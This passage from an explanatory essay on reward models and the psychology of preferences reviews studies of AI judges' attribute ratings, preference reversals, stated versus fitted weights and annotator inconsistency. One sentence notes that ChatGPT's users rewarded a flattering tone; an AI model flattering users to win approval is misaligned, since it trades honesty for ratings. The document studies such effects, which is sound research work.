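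Some attribute ratings are partly independent of the overall impression. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) asked judges for an overall preference and for preferences on five criteria. Style scores correlated perfectly with overall scores, but conciseness scores correlated only weakly. Conciseness is easy to see and isn't always a virtue, so a judge can call an answer long-winded and still prefer it.

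### Same attributes, different winners

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of the question, suggests the opposite. It gave 21 AI judges about 50,000 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets. The judges chose an overall winner for each pair and, in a separate request for each attribute, compared the two answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, humor and factual accuracy. They made each attribute comparison twice, with the answers in opposite orders, for a total of 182.7 million requests.

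Cao, Liu and colleagues found that judges usually agreed about individual attributes even when they chose different winners. If overall preference had determined the attribute comparisons, those judges should have disagreed about most attributes too. After excluding two small models that mostly picked whichever answer came second, pairs of judges agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons when they chose different winners and on 91.9% when they chose the same one. In one case, the 19 remaining judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans, but all 19 found the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer found the first more insightful.

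The 85.9% agreement counts only comparisons where each judge gave the same answer in both orders, which was true of just 22% of the comparisons where they chose different winners. With a single reading of each pair, agreement falls to 69.5%, compared with about 50% by chance. On single readings, judges also agreed no more often about attributes (76.5%) than about winners (76.7%). So the judges agree on clear differences between answers, but they often have no settled view of an attribute.

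The form of the questions may also have helped. A judge had to say which answer had more of an attribute, not which was better. A judge can call an answer more verbose without approving or disapproving of it.

Cao and colleagues also had seven people judge 23 pairs of answers, chosen so that the differences were easy to inspect, and compare each pair on two or three attributes. For the 21 pairs on which the AI judges had disagreed, the raters agreed on the winner 57.6% of the time and on the attributes 92.8% of the time. The raters chose the winner first, which should have made a halo effect more likely. Yet even when two raters had chosen different winners, they agreed on 89.9% of the attributes. This shows that people can separate the two kinds of judgment, but not how often they do, because the researchers picked both the pairs and the attributes.

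### The attributes that matter most

The average is high, but agreement varies widely between attributes. The table shows how often two judges agreed on some of these attributes. It includes all 21 judges, but only the comparisons whose result didn't depend on the order of the answers.

| Attribute | Same winner | Different winners |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| Harmfulness | 92.2% | 91.5% |
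| Specificity | 92.6% | 89.7% |
| Clarity | 85.0% | 70.1% |
| Quality of strategy | 91.0% | 68.4% |
| Correctness of the final answer | 91.9% | 66.0% |
| Factual accuracy | 86.9% | 64.2% |

Judges who chose different winners still agreed about which answer was longer, but they agreed much less about which one was right. In general, the more an attribute counted in the judges' verdicts, the less these judges agreed about it, though harmfulness was an exception. Average agreement was 87.1% for the quarter of attributes that counted least and 76.8% for the quarter that counted most.

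The drop for correctness has two possible explanations. A judge may be more likely to rate an answer correct if it already prefers that answer, which would be a halo effect. Or the judge may prefer an answer because it rated that answer correct, which is how a structured reward model is supposed to work. The figures fit both explanations, and the separate requests don't show which is right, since the judge still read both answers in full each time.

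Another analysis by Cao and colleagues offers some evidence against a strong halo effect. They fitted a weighted sum of each judge's attribute comparisons to predict its choice of winner, and the prediction was right 82.2% of the time. When they replaced each judge's comparisons with the majority view of all 19 judges and refitted the weights, accuracy was 82.0%. It should have fallen much more if a judge's comparisons had mostly reflected its own preference, although the majority view may also be less noisy, which could hide some of the loss. In a cruder test, they used one judge's comparisons with the weights fitted for each of the others, and accuracy fell to 73.9%.

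The fitted weights differed between judges. One of Google's Gemma models gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and another gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. Each judge's weights were similar when estimated from different halves of the data. Differences in weights could therefore explain why judges that agree on the attributes choose different winners. When two judges had both settled at least 20 attributes and agreed on all of them, they still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. They may also have disagreed about attributes that one of them left unsettled.

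Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute comparisons but fitted new weights to the recorded preferences in each dataset. On pairs not used for fitting, average agreement with those preferences rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. The preferences came from people in nine datasets, an AI model in two, and benchmark labels in six. One benchmark contributed heavily to the gain because its preferred answers had a distinctive style. Without it, the gain was 3.99 percentage points.

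The gain from the new weights shows that the 87 comparisons contained information that the judge's own verdict had not used well. If the comparisons had all repeated one opinion, new weights could have done little more than strengthen or reverse it. But much of the gain came from a few attributes. For the four judges tested this way, the six most heavily weighted attributes in each dataset gave gains of 2.5 to 4.8 points, compared with 3.5 to 5.7 points for all 87.

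Reweighting adapted all four judges better than further training did when both used 256 labeled pairs from each dataset, but further training on all the available pairs did better for three of them. Putting the same six attributes in a rubric and leaving the judge to weigh them did worse than reweighting for three judges and about equally well for the fourth.

### When separate scores carry separate information

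A separate score is informative to the extent that it depends on something other than the overall impression. A reader can see verbosity on the page. Spelling mistakes can also be pointed to, which may be why the order of scoring didn't affect the essay readers' scores for conventions. But annotators can't judge factual accuracy from the page alone. Those who don't look anything up have to go by how the answer sounds, so their accuracy scores measure confidence and polish as much as truth.

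This is a problem for structured reward models because accuracy is often the rating that designers most want to protect from the influence of a pleasing style. Asking about accuracy in a separate request can help, but the judge still needs independent evidence, such as a reference answer, a search result or a program that checks the calculation. Without it, ratings of additional attributes may mostly repeat the same overall impression, so averaging them helps little.

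Designers can test for this by changing one attribute at a time, much as Nisbett and Wilson changed the lecturer's manner. They could rewrite the dense heat-pump answer in a friendlier tone without changing the physics, and see whether its accuracy score rises. They could also insert a wrong figure into the clear answer and see whether its clarity score falls. If it does, a single factual error lowers both scores, and accuracy counts for more than its stated weight.

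## Do people have stable weights for a model to learn?

Even with perfect attribute scores, heat-pump answer A wins under some weights and B under others. ArmoRM learns its weights from past comparisons and applies them to new answers, which makes sense only if people's weights stay stable from one judgment to the next. Psychologists have found that the weights shift with the form of the question, which other options are shown, and how finely someone has divided up the attributes. The weights can also shift during a single decision, which is called a coherence shift.

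### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

The classic evidence comes from gambling. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) gave 173 students pairs of imaginary bets. Each pair had a safe bet and a long shot with about the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price they would sell each bet for.

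Anyone who would rather play the safe bet than the long shot should ask at least as much money to sell it. But 127 of the students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. Careless answers would produce reversals in both directions, but 144 students never chose the long shot and then asked more for the safe bet. The students also reported equally strong preferences whether or not they went on to reverse them.

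Fourteen other students went through a slower version with real money. They chose from each pair three times, with a reminder of their earlier choices before the third, and then played the bets on a roulette wheel. In 32% of cases they chose the safe bet and put a higher price on the long shot. They did the opposite in 5%.

Another experiment used 49 pairs of bets that varied more. The amounts students could lose strongly affected which bet they chose but not the prices they named, while the amounts they could win affected their prices but not their choices. Lichtenstein and Slovic think a person setting a price starts from the amount to win and lowers it to account for the odds and the possible loss, while a person choosing between two bets has no such starting point. A researcher who fitted a weighted sum to the choices would therefore get quite different weights from one who fitted it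 to the prices.

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes how two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, set out to discredit the finding. They listed 13 ways the experiments might have gone wrong, including that students might behave oddly around psychologists, and designed their own experiments to rule them out. The reversals remained. Other economists eventually eliminated the reversals, but only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, conditions that annotators seldom work under.

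Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering a question, instead of reporting one they already had. This applies mainly to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as those between jobs or surgical treatments. An annotator comparing two condolence notes for the first time is in a similar position.

Checking a dataset for contradictions may not reveal the problem. Slovic reports that he, Tversky and Kahneman found in 1990 that only 10% of reversals came from circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A). The other 90% came from the change of question. Developers could therefore find almost no circular preferences in their comparisons and still get weights that apply only to comparisons.

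### Different weights for different tasks

Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, turned this idea into a model. For an option $x$ with two attributes, the value that guides a person in task $t$ is

$$V_t(x) = a_t\,F(x_1) + b_t\,G(x_2)$$

Here $F$ and $G$ convert the attributes into values and stay the same in every task, while the weights $a_t$ and $b_t$ depend on the task. If $x_1$ is the more important attribute, which they call the prominent one, the model predicts that

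$$\frac{a_{\text{choice}}}{b_{\text{choice}}} > \frac{a_{\text{matching}}}{b_{\text{matching}}}$$

In a matching task, a person fills in a missing figure to make two options equally attractive.

One of their problems described two road safety programs. Program X would save more lives than program Y, but at a higher cost per life saved. When people chose between the programs, 67% took X. Other people saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programs equally attractive. If X's cost was missing and someone filled in $40 million, that person should choose Y when X costs $55 million, as it did in the original problem. By this reasoning, only 4% of the people who did this matching task would have chosen X.

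Tversky and colleagues suggest that people choosing between options often take the one that is better on the most important attribute, which is easy to do and to justify. Filling in a missing figure, by contrast, forces them to decide how much money a life is worth. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* generalizes this explanation by proposing that the most important attribute counts for more when people are trying to tell options apart than when they are trying to make them equal.

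Reward data seldom include matching tasks, but they often include ratings. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect* (Fischer and Hawkins, 1993) places ratings between choosing and matching in how much weight people give the most important attribute. The same annotator may therefore give accuracy more weight when picking the better of two answers than when scoring each out of ten.

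People may change how they combine attributes from one task to another, as well as how they weight them. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) collected judgments of gambles that did not fit contingent weighting. Under certain conditions, people seemed to add the value of the prize and the probability of winning it when they rated a bet's attractiveness, but to multiply the two when they priced the bet. A bet with a huge prize and no chance of winning would then be rated somewhat attractive but priced at nothing. If the rule does change, a designer can't correct for that by fitting a second set of weights.

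### One answer at a time or two side by side

Ratings and comparisons also differ in how many options a person sees at once. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) asked students what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the smaller one and $20 for the larger one. Students who saw both offered an average of $19 for the smaller one and $27 for the larger one.

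Hsee argues that an attribute that is hard to judge in isolation has little influence until people can compare it with a second option. For example, few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but anyone can see that a torn cover is bad. The effect can even make people prefer less to more. Hsee (1998) found that people valued a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware more highly than a set with the same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones, but only when they judged the sets separately. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, later reviewed many studies with such reversals.

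Some of the difference between choosing and pricing may come from the same source, since people usually choose between two options but price them one at a time. Schmeltzer, Caverni and Warglien (2004), in *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?*, had people choose and price bets shown either separately or together. In both tasks, people favored riskier bets when they saw the bets separately and safer ones when they saw them together.

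Accuracy, like the number of entries, is hard to judge without a comparison. An annotator who sees only answer B, which reads well, has little reason to suspect mistakes. The mistakes are easier to notice next to answer A, which contradicts it. Comparisons should therefore help annotators take accuracy into account. But people who use an AI system usually read one answer at a time. A reward model trained on comparisons predicts what people prefer when they can see an alternative, and one trained on thumbs-up clicks predicts how they react when they can't. A flattering tone is easy to judge without an alternative, which may be one reason ChatGPT's users rewarded it.

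*Evidence Accumulates for Individual Attributes during Value-Based Decisions* (Lee and Hare, 2021) examined six datasets in which people rated snacks and also chose between pairs of them. The relative importance of the snacks' attributes differed reliably between the two tasks. Models that let this importance vary predicted people's choices, response times and confidence better than models that kept it constant.

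Still, ratings and choices mostly agree. In the food study *Value certainty and choice confidence are multidimensional constructs that guide decision-making*, 77% of choices matched the same people's overall ratings, and random error must account for some of the mismatches. Changing the task probably matters most when the options are close in value. Close options are common in reward training, where both answers often come from the same model.

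### Mixing ratings and comparisons

A developer who has both ratings and comparisons may want to fit one set of weights to all the data. Suppose an annotator gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 when she compares the heat-pump answers and 0.5 when she rates them. In both cases, she splits the remaining weight equally between clarity and brevity. Suppose also that a model fitted to equal amounts of both kinds of data learns weights halfway between her two sets.

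| | Weight on accuracy | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her comparisons | 0.60 | 7.20 | 6.80 |
| Her ratings | 0.50 | 6.75 | 7.00 |
| Model fitted to both | 0.55 | 6.98 | 6.90 |

She prefers A when comparing and B when rating, and the model scores the two answers almost equally. More comparisons and ratings would make the estimate of 0.55 more precise, but no closer to how she judges in either task.

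ArmoRM avoids part of this problem because it learns attribute scores from ratings but learns the weights only from comparisons. However, two of its 19 outputs predict overall ratings, which already reflect how raters weighted the attributes when rating.

Fischer and Hawkins found that when people judged how strongly they preferred one option to another, the prominent attribute counted about as much as it does in choices. So a developer who wants more information from each comparison could ask how much better the winner is, which should fit with the choices more easily than separate scores out of ten. To measure the problem directly, developers could have the same annotators rate and compare the same answers, fit weights to each set of judgments, and see how far the weights differ.

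### Two faults in stated weights

Designers can also ask people how much each attribute matters instead of estimating the weights. Even people who know what they value can give misleading answers, because the right weight depends on how the designer has set up the attributes.

One fault is that people don't account enough for range when they weight attributes. Whether salary matters more than vacation in choosing a job depends on the jobs on offer. Vacation should probably decide if the salaries differ by $500 and the vacations by four weeks, but probably not if the salaries differ by $50,000. A weight in a weighted sum therefore has to reflect both the importance of the attribute and the distance between the worst and best options on it. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, found that people adjust their weights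 too little when the range changes.

In the heat-pump table, accuracy has a scale of 0 to 10 and a weight of 0.6. Suppose an AI system's answers all score between 6 and 9 for accuracy, and the developer stretches the scale so that 6 becomes 0 and 9 becomes 10. The gap between A and B grows from three points to ten. To keep the same trade-off with clarity and brevity, the new weight $w$ has to satisfy

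$$10\,w = 3 \times 0.6$$

so $w$ should be 0.18. An annotator who still says 0.6 makes accuracy count more than three times as much as before. With the other weights left at 0.2, A's lead grows from 0.4 to 4.6, and the Bradley–Terry formula raises its chance of winning from 60% to 99%. Decision analysts try to prevent this by asking about a specific change, such as how much it would matter if accuracy went from the worst score on the list to the best.

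The other fault is the splitting effect. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had people weight three objectives, each described by either one or two attributes. People gave an objective more total weight when it was described by two attributes rather than one, although splitting an objective should only divide its weight between the parts.

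The heat-pump answers show how much this can matter. B wins when accuracy, clarity and brevity are weighted equally. A designer might then split accuracy into separate items for the physics, the efficiency figures and the effect of cold weather. If A scores 9 and B scores 6 on each of these, and all five items are weighted equally, the totals change as follows.

| Number of accuracy items | Accuracy's share of the weight | Answer A | Answer B |
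|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 6.00 | 7.33 |
| 2 | 50% | 6.75 | 7.00 |
| 3 | 60% | 7.20 | 6.80 |

With three accuracy items, A wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about the answers or about accuracy. An annotator dividing 100 points among the five items could prevent this by giving each accuracy item about 11 points. The splitting effect is the tendency to give these items more, and A wins once the three accuracy items total more than about 54 points.

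Rubrics carry the same risk. If the score is the share of criteria met, the number of criteria on a topic determines its weight. If a language model tends to write five criteria about facts and one about tone, facts will tend to count five times as much as tone, whether or not anyone wanted that.

### The same question on another day

Weights can also change when the question stays the same. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. People saw eight facts about each patient, such as number of dependent children, years of life a transplant would add and time on the waiting list. Each session included 60 comparisons. Six comparisons came up twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the position of the patients shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize the repeats. The results cover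 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

On average, people departed from their own usual answer to a repeated comparison 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven facts favored one patient and one favored the other, and less consistent when equal numbers of facts favored each. No model that gives a fixed answer to each comparison could predict more than about 80% of answers correctly on the least stable comparisons.

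Keswani and colleagues also fitted a weighted sum to each person's answers in each session, then used the fitted models to predict 10,000 random comparisons. A person's models from two sessions tended to agree less when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was only −0.12. Sixty answers give only a rough estimate of eight weights, so the two models would disagree somewhat even if the person never changed. But that estimation error shouldn't grow with the time between sessions, so it can't easily explain the decline in agreement.

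One group of 147 people gave steady answers that produced steady models, and they relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. Another 153 people had unsteady answers and models, and they kept changing how much importance they gave to different facts. When Keswani and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry neural network on each person's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group. In three of four tests, the error rate for that group also rose significantly with time after training. A developer who collects weights only once would therefore serve some people well and others badly.

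An unsteady answer can also come from someone who has no preference at all. People often answer anyway, to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for them in PRISM, a collection of chatbot ratings whose participants also stated how much various qualities mattered to them. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions.

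The researchers classified 44 cases in which a participant rated the same answer twice and gave scores at least 15 points apart. They counted 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of the 14, a participant scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, perhaps because the reply seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers based these labels on their own view of which content gives people something to have a preference about, not on what the participants were thinking.

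In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. When prompts had the same meaning but different wording, annotators rated them more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The annotators' errors had not canceled out, because the more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half.

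The filtered verdicts aren't necessarily better, since removing annotators at random would also flip some narrow majorities. An annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model, and note that consistency checks can't detect when annotators interpret a word differently from one another. For example, one annotator may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean supportive. Scoring separate attributes should reduce this problem if the attributes have clearer names than "helpful".

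Judging can also change the criteria. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), after observing nine practitioners who graded language models' outputs while setting up automatic checks. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but worked out those criteria partly by grading. They added criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and reinterpreted criteria they already had.

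The first 20 grades in a batch may therefore follow a different standard from the last 20, even if the same person gave them all. Designers can ask graders to review the early ones. CE-RM has the opposite limitation because its criteria are fixed before it reads an answer, and only the "Other Point(s)" item can cover anything new that the answers reveal.

### Which changes should a model learn?

Some of this variation is reasonable. A person can want accuracy in a dosage calculation and warmth in a condolence note without changing her mind, and a gating network can learn different weights for the two prompts. Changes over time can also be improvements. The people in the kidney study who came to rely on fewer facts may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a model should learn their later weights. But they may also have been tired, and then it should learn the earlier ones.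 Keswani and colleagues conclude that developers can't distinguish these explanations from choices alone and need to collect people's reasons as well.

If the goal is normative fidelity, one could show people their own conflicting answers and ask whether they would defend the difference. Many would defend caring more about warmth in a condolence note than elsewhere, but few would defend rating the same dangerous request 0 at one time and 100 at another.

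Standard reward models already allow for some inconsistency. The Bradley–Terry formula is a random-utility model, meaning it treats the value a person places on an answer as varying randomly from one judgment to the next. If an annotator picks A 75% of the time, the formula represents this as a score gap of about 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such a weak preference can be reasonable. The formula also predicts that people will be least consistent when two options have similar scores, as the kidney study found.

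But random variation around one set of weights doesn't explain why the gambling reversals went mostly in one direction, or why the average harm ratings differed between consistent and inconsistent annotators. Developers can add terms to the model for the form of the question, the annotator or the date, if they have recorded them.

Even then, the model can't distinguish an annotator who picks at random because she doesn't care from one who is torn between two good reasons. Both choose A half the time, so the model scores the two answers equally. That may not harm training, but it matters more to a developer deciding what to do next. Asking the first annotator again wastes money, while the second may need a clearer question or an answer suited to her own priorities.

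A more ambitious response is to help people form their preferences well. Slovic quotes a proposal that researchers who survey people's values should work as architects, "not as archaeologists" uncovering what is there. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested something similar with a simple game. A vehicle loses a point for every move, gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned these rules and then said which of two short paths they preferred.

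People can judge such paths in at least two ways, by the points earned so far or by how far the vehicle has departed from the best possible route. A vehicle that stops for coins may be ahead on points but farther from its destination. When the researchers displayed one of these measures for each path, people's preferences moved towards it, even though nobody had told them to use it. Training people to calculate a measure also moved their preferences towards it. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were significant only in some cases.

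The training carried over only partly to a new game. People who had learned to count points still did so, but those who had learned the harder measure did not apply it, perhaps because they were tired. More consistent preferences didn't always lead to better reward models. Training people to use the harder measure helped the resulting models play the original game well, but training people to count points did not.

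Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aimed to change how people expressed their preferences without changing what they valued. They could separate the two because they had taught everyone the scoring rules. Condolence notes have no such rules, and if people construct their preferences while judging, an interface may change what they value as well as how they express it. An annotator trained to score accuracy, clarity and brevity and then add the scores would become easier for a structured reward model to predict. But this would be because she had been taught the model's method, so it would not show that people judge that way on their own.

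## Can people say which attributes drive their judgments?

Designers can estimate people's weights from many choices, or just ask. Rubric authors already state weights when they label one criterion essential and another optional. Chatbot companies invite users to write down what they want, usually in broad terms such as accurate, concise or creative.

Some stated weights set a standard rather than describe how people judge. A hospital can decide that getting the dose right should count most in medical answers without knowing what sways its doctors. But people's self-knowledge matters when a designer uses their stated weights to predict which answers they will prefer, because an annotator may sincerely say that accuracy comes first and still tend to pick the longer answer.

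### Explanations that come from theories

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked why they liked or chose something, people give a reason that fits their theory of what usually causes such a response. That reason can be correct, but only because the theory happens to be correct. People's reports should therefore be accurate when the real influence is easy to notice and sounds plausible, and inaccurate otherwise.

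In one experiment, 52 shoppers said which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the interviewers asked about it. In another experiment, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name a detergent. Across eight such tests, the word pairs raised the frequency of the expected answer (here "Tide") from 10% to 20%. The students remembered the word pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

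People also reported being influenced by details that had no effect. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. The scene moved students just as much when a passage about the baby's messy crib was left out. Yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it increased the emotional impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect, as one would expect if both groups relied on a shared theory of what makes writing moving.

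The students who watched the cold lecturer got cause and effect backwards. They said that his looks, accent and mannerisms had made them like him less, and denied that their dislike of him had affected how they rated those features.

Nisbett and Wilson admit they picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, so these experiments can't show how often people are wrong generally. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) also disputes the stocking result. Shoppers examined the stockings from left to right. If they preferred each new pair as long as it seemed no worse than the one before, they would end up choosing the rightmost pair, and they would be correct to say they had judged quality. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and picks the last one. It would be odd to say the day of the week had unconsciously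 influenced her.

A commentary published with Newell and Shanks's paper adds that because the stockings were identical, shoppers had no good reason to choose one pair over another, so any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. These objections don't apply to the Updike experiment. If the 86% had been right about the passage, the average impact should have been higher for the students who read it than for those who didn't.

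People can even explain choices they didn't make, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. Johansson and colleagues (2005) had people pick the more attractive of two photographed faces, and sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most people didn't notice the switch and explained why they had picked that face. Their explanations of real choices may still have been true, but a fluent explanation doesn't establish what caused a choice. The same goes for the comments annotators write to justify their verdicts.

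### Comparing stated weights with fitted ones

These experiments test one influence at a time, but a designer needs weights for a whole list of attributes. Policy capturing can check the weights a judge states. Researchers fit a weighted sum of the attributes, or cues, to the judge's ratings of many cases to estimate how much each cue counted, as Hoffman did with ratings of intelligence. The judge then states the weights, often by dividing 100 points among the cues. Researchers usually measure self-insight as the correlation between the stated and fitted weights.

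Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in 1971 and found "serious discrepancies". Judges tended to overstate the importance of minor cues and understate that of major ones. Newell and Shanks describe a 1972 study in which 13 stockbrokers rated stocks using eight pieces of information. The weights the brokers stated had a correlation of only 0.34 with the weights fitted to their ratings.

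In 1989 and 1992, Reilly and Doherty showed people several sets of fitted weights and asked them to pick out their own. People did this far better than the earlier studies would suggest. Harries and colleagues later repeated the test with doctors who had made prescribing decisions about 130 hypothetical patients. Ten months afterwards, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of fitted weights and chose the three that looked most like their own policy. The doctor's own chart was among the three 48% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

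People can recognize their own weights more easily than they can state them. People in Reilly and Doherty's studies showed only poor to moderate insight by the usual correlation measure, and for almost all of them, weights fitted to their judgments predicted new judgments better than their stated weights did. So a developer with enough of someone's judgments to fit weights will usually do better using the fitted weights than the stated ones.

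Part of the mismatch may come from the way researchers ask. "How important is cholesterol?" could mean how well it predicts heart disease or how much it affected the doctor's own decisions. Judges also state their weights only once, after dozens or hundreds of cases. Lagnado and colleagues avoided this problem in 2006 by having people rate, after every prediction, how much they had relied on each cue. These ratings correlated strongly with the fitted weights, and giving them didn't change the accuracy of people's predictions.

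Another problem arises when researchers independently vary cues that normally go together. A doctor might treat excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable signs, sometimes using one and sometimes the other. The doctor would call both very important, but the fitted weight on each would be moderate. An annotator could easily do the same with clarity and good organization. Reilly and Doherty found closer agreement between stated and fitted weights when they kept the natural correlations between cues.

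People may also use rules that weights can't express. Ikomi and Guion interviewed 19 flight instructors about how they made their judgments. For 12 of them, the policies they described predicted their judgments better than fitted weights did. Points or importance ratings might have missed something that these 12 knew and could put into words.

### When the attributes are on the screen

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, dealt with several of these problems. Earlier researchers had often assumed that everybody uses a weighted sum, so people who used a simpler method could seem to lack insight. Morris and colleagues fitted several methods to each person's choices and asked people which method they used as well as how they weighted the attributes.

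Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two movies. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as a home's size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that questions about it would follow. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of three shortcuts and said whether they had used each one:

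- deciding on a single attribute;
- counting every attribute they cared about equally;
- noting only which option was better on each attribute, not by how much.

The shortcuts can be combined, which makes six possible methods besides the full weighted sum. Only about 40% of participants seem to have used the full sum.

The researchers tested whether participants knew more about themselves than an outsider could work out. They showed each participant's choices to an observer, who had to infer the participant's weights and method and earned more money for greater accuracy.

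| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Average correlation for observers | 0.63 | not tested | 0.32 |
| Participants who named their full method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

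Someone guessing at random would have named the right method about 17% of the time. About half the participants in the home studies had used a single attribute, which makes the weights easy to report, but the second row shows that the others did nearly as well. The researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44. Only three of them guessed as high as 0.80. The scientists were almost exactly right about the share of people who would name their method correctly.

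Participants identified what drove their choices more accurately than observers did, which is the best evidence against Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people explain their own behavior no better than outsiders do. Participants may have relied on theories about themselves, such as "I hate small homes", rather than on introspection. Morris and colleagues doubt this is the whole explanation, partly because people with more experience of choosing homes or movies weren't any more accurate. The distinction matters little to a designer, who can use accurate weights from either source.

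A high correlation between stated and fitted weights doesn't guarantee that both favor the same answer. Suppose an annotator's fitted weights for accuracy, clarity and brevity are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and she reports 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The correlation is 1 because the reported weights increase linearly with the fitted ones, but heat-pump answer A wins under her fitted weights and B wins under her reported ones. Stated weights may therefore be good enough when one answer is clearly better, but lead to the wrong choice when the answers are close.

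Accuracy also varied between people, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits Morris and colleagues measured, including how insightful people thought they were, reliably predicted who would be accurate. A developer therefore can't find the accurate reporters by asking people how well they know what drives their judgments.

The main limit is that participants saw the attributes in a table, so they didn't have to work out for themselves that they might care about kitchen quality, or judge how good the kitchen was. An annotator reading two explanations of a heat pump has to do both, and may respond to features that nobody has named. Morris and colleagues suspect that people are less aware of an attribute's influence when nothing draws their attention to it. They add that when social biases are involved, people may not know what sways them, or may not want to admit it.

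### What people say they want from a chatbot

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied self-reports without such a table. They used PRISM, where 1,396 participants first used sliders to rate how important seven qualities of AI answers were to them, including creativity, safety, and being factual and informative. Each participant then held up to seven conversations. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 rated answers from 21 models.

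Chen and colleagues calculated 12 features from the text of each answer. They designed seven of these to match the seven qualities on the sliders. The other five, such as length and the use of lists and headings, had no slider. They then let the weight on each feature depend on what the participant had said:

$$\text{weight of feature } k \text{ for person } i = \beta_k + \gamma_k S_{ik}$$

$S_{ik}$ is how important person $i$ said the matching quality was, relative to the other six. $\beta_k$ is the weight for someone who gave that quality average importance, and $\gamma_k$ is how much the weight rises when the stated importance rises by one standard deviation. If people reward the qualities they say are important, $\gamma_k$ should be positive.

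The average across the seven qualities was 0.09 rating points, which was not significantly different from zero. This is only weak evidence that people have little idea what they reward, because the text measures were crude. The one for "factual and informative" counted numbers and capitalized words, and it was barely related to how factual and informative participants thought the answers were. Someone can care a lot about facts without caring how many numbers an answer contains.

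The result changed when Chen and colleagues replaced the text measures with other participants' judgments, averaging how creative, factual or safe they had found each of the 21 models' answers. The average $\gamma_k$ was then 0.93. For example, participants who cared more about creativity tended to give higher ratings to models that others found creative. Pairing each priority with the wrong quality gave an average of −0.06, so a general preference for good models doesn't alone explain the result.

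The two figures don't fairly compare perceived qualities with features of the text, because an average over many people's impressions is much less noisy than a count of words in one answer, and it describes the model rather than the particular answer. But the results show that the sliders contained information about people's tastes that the text measures had missed.

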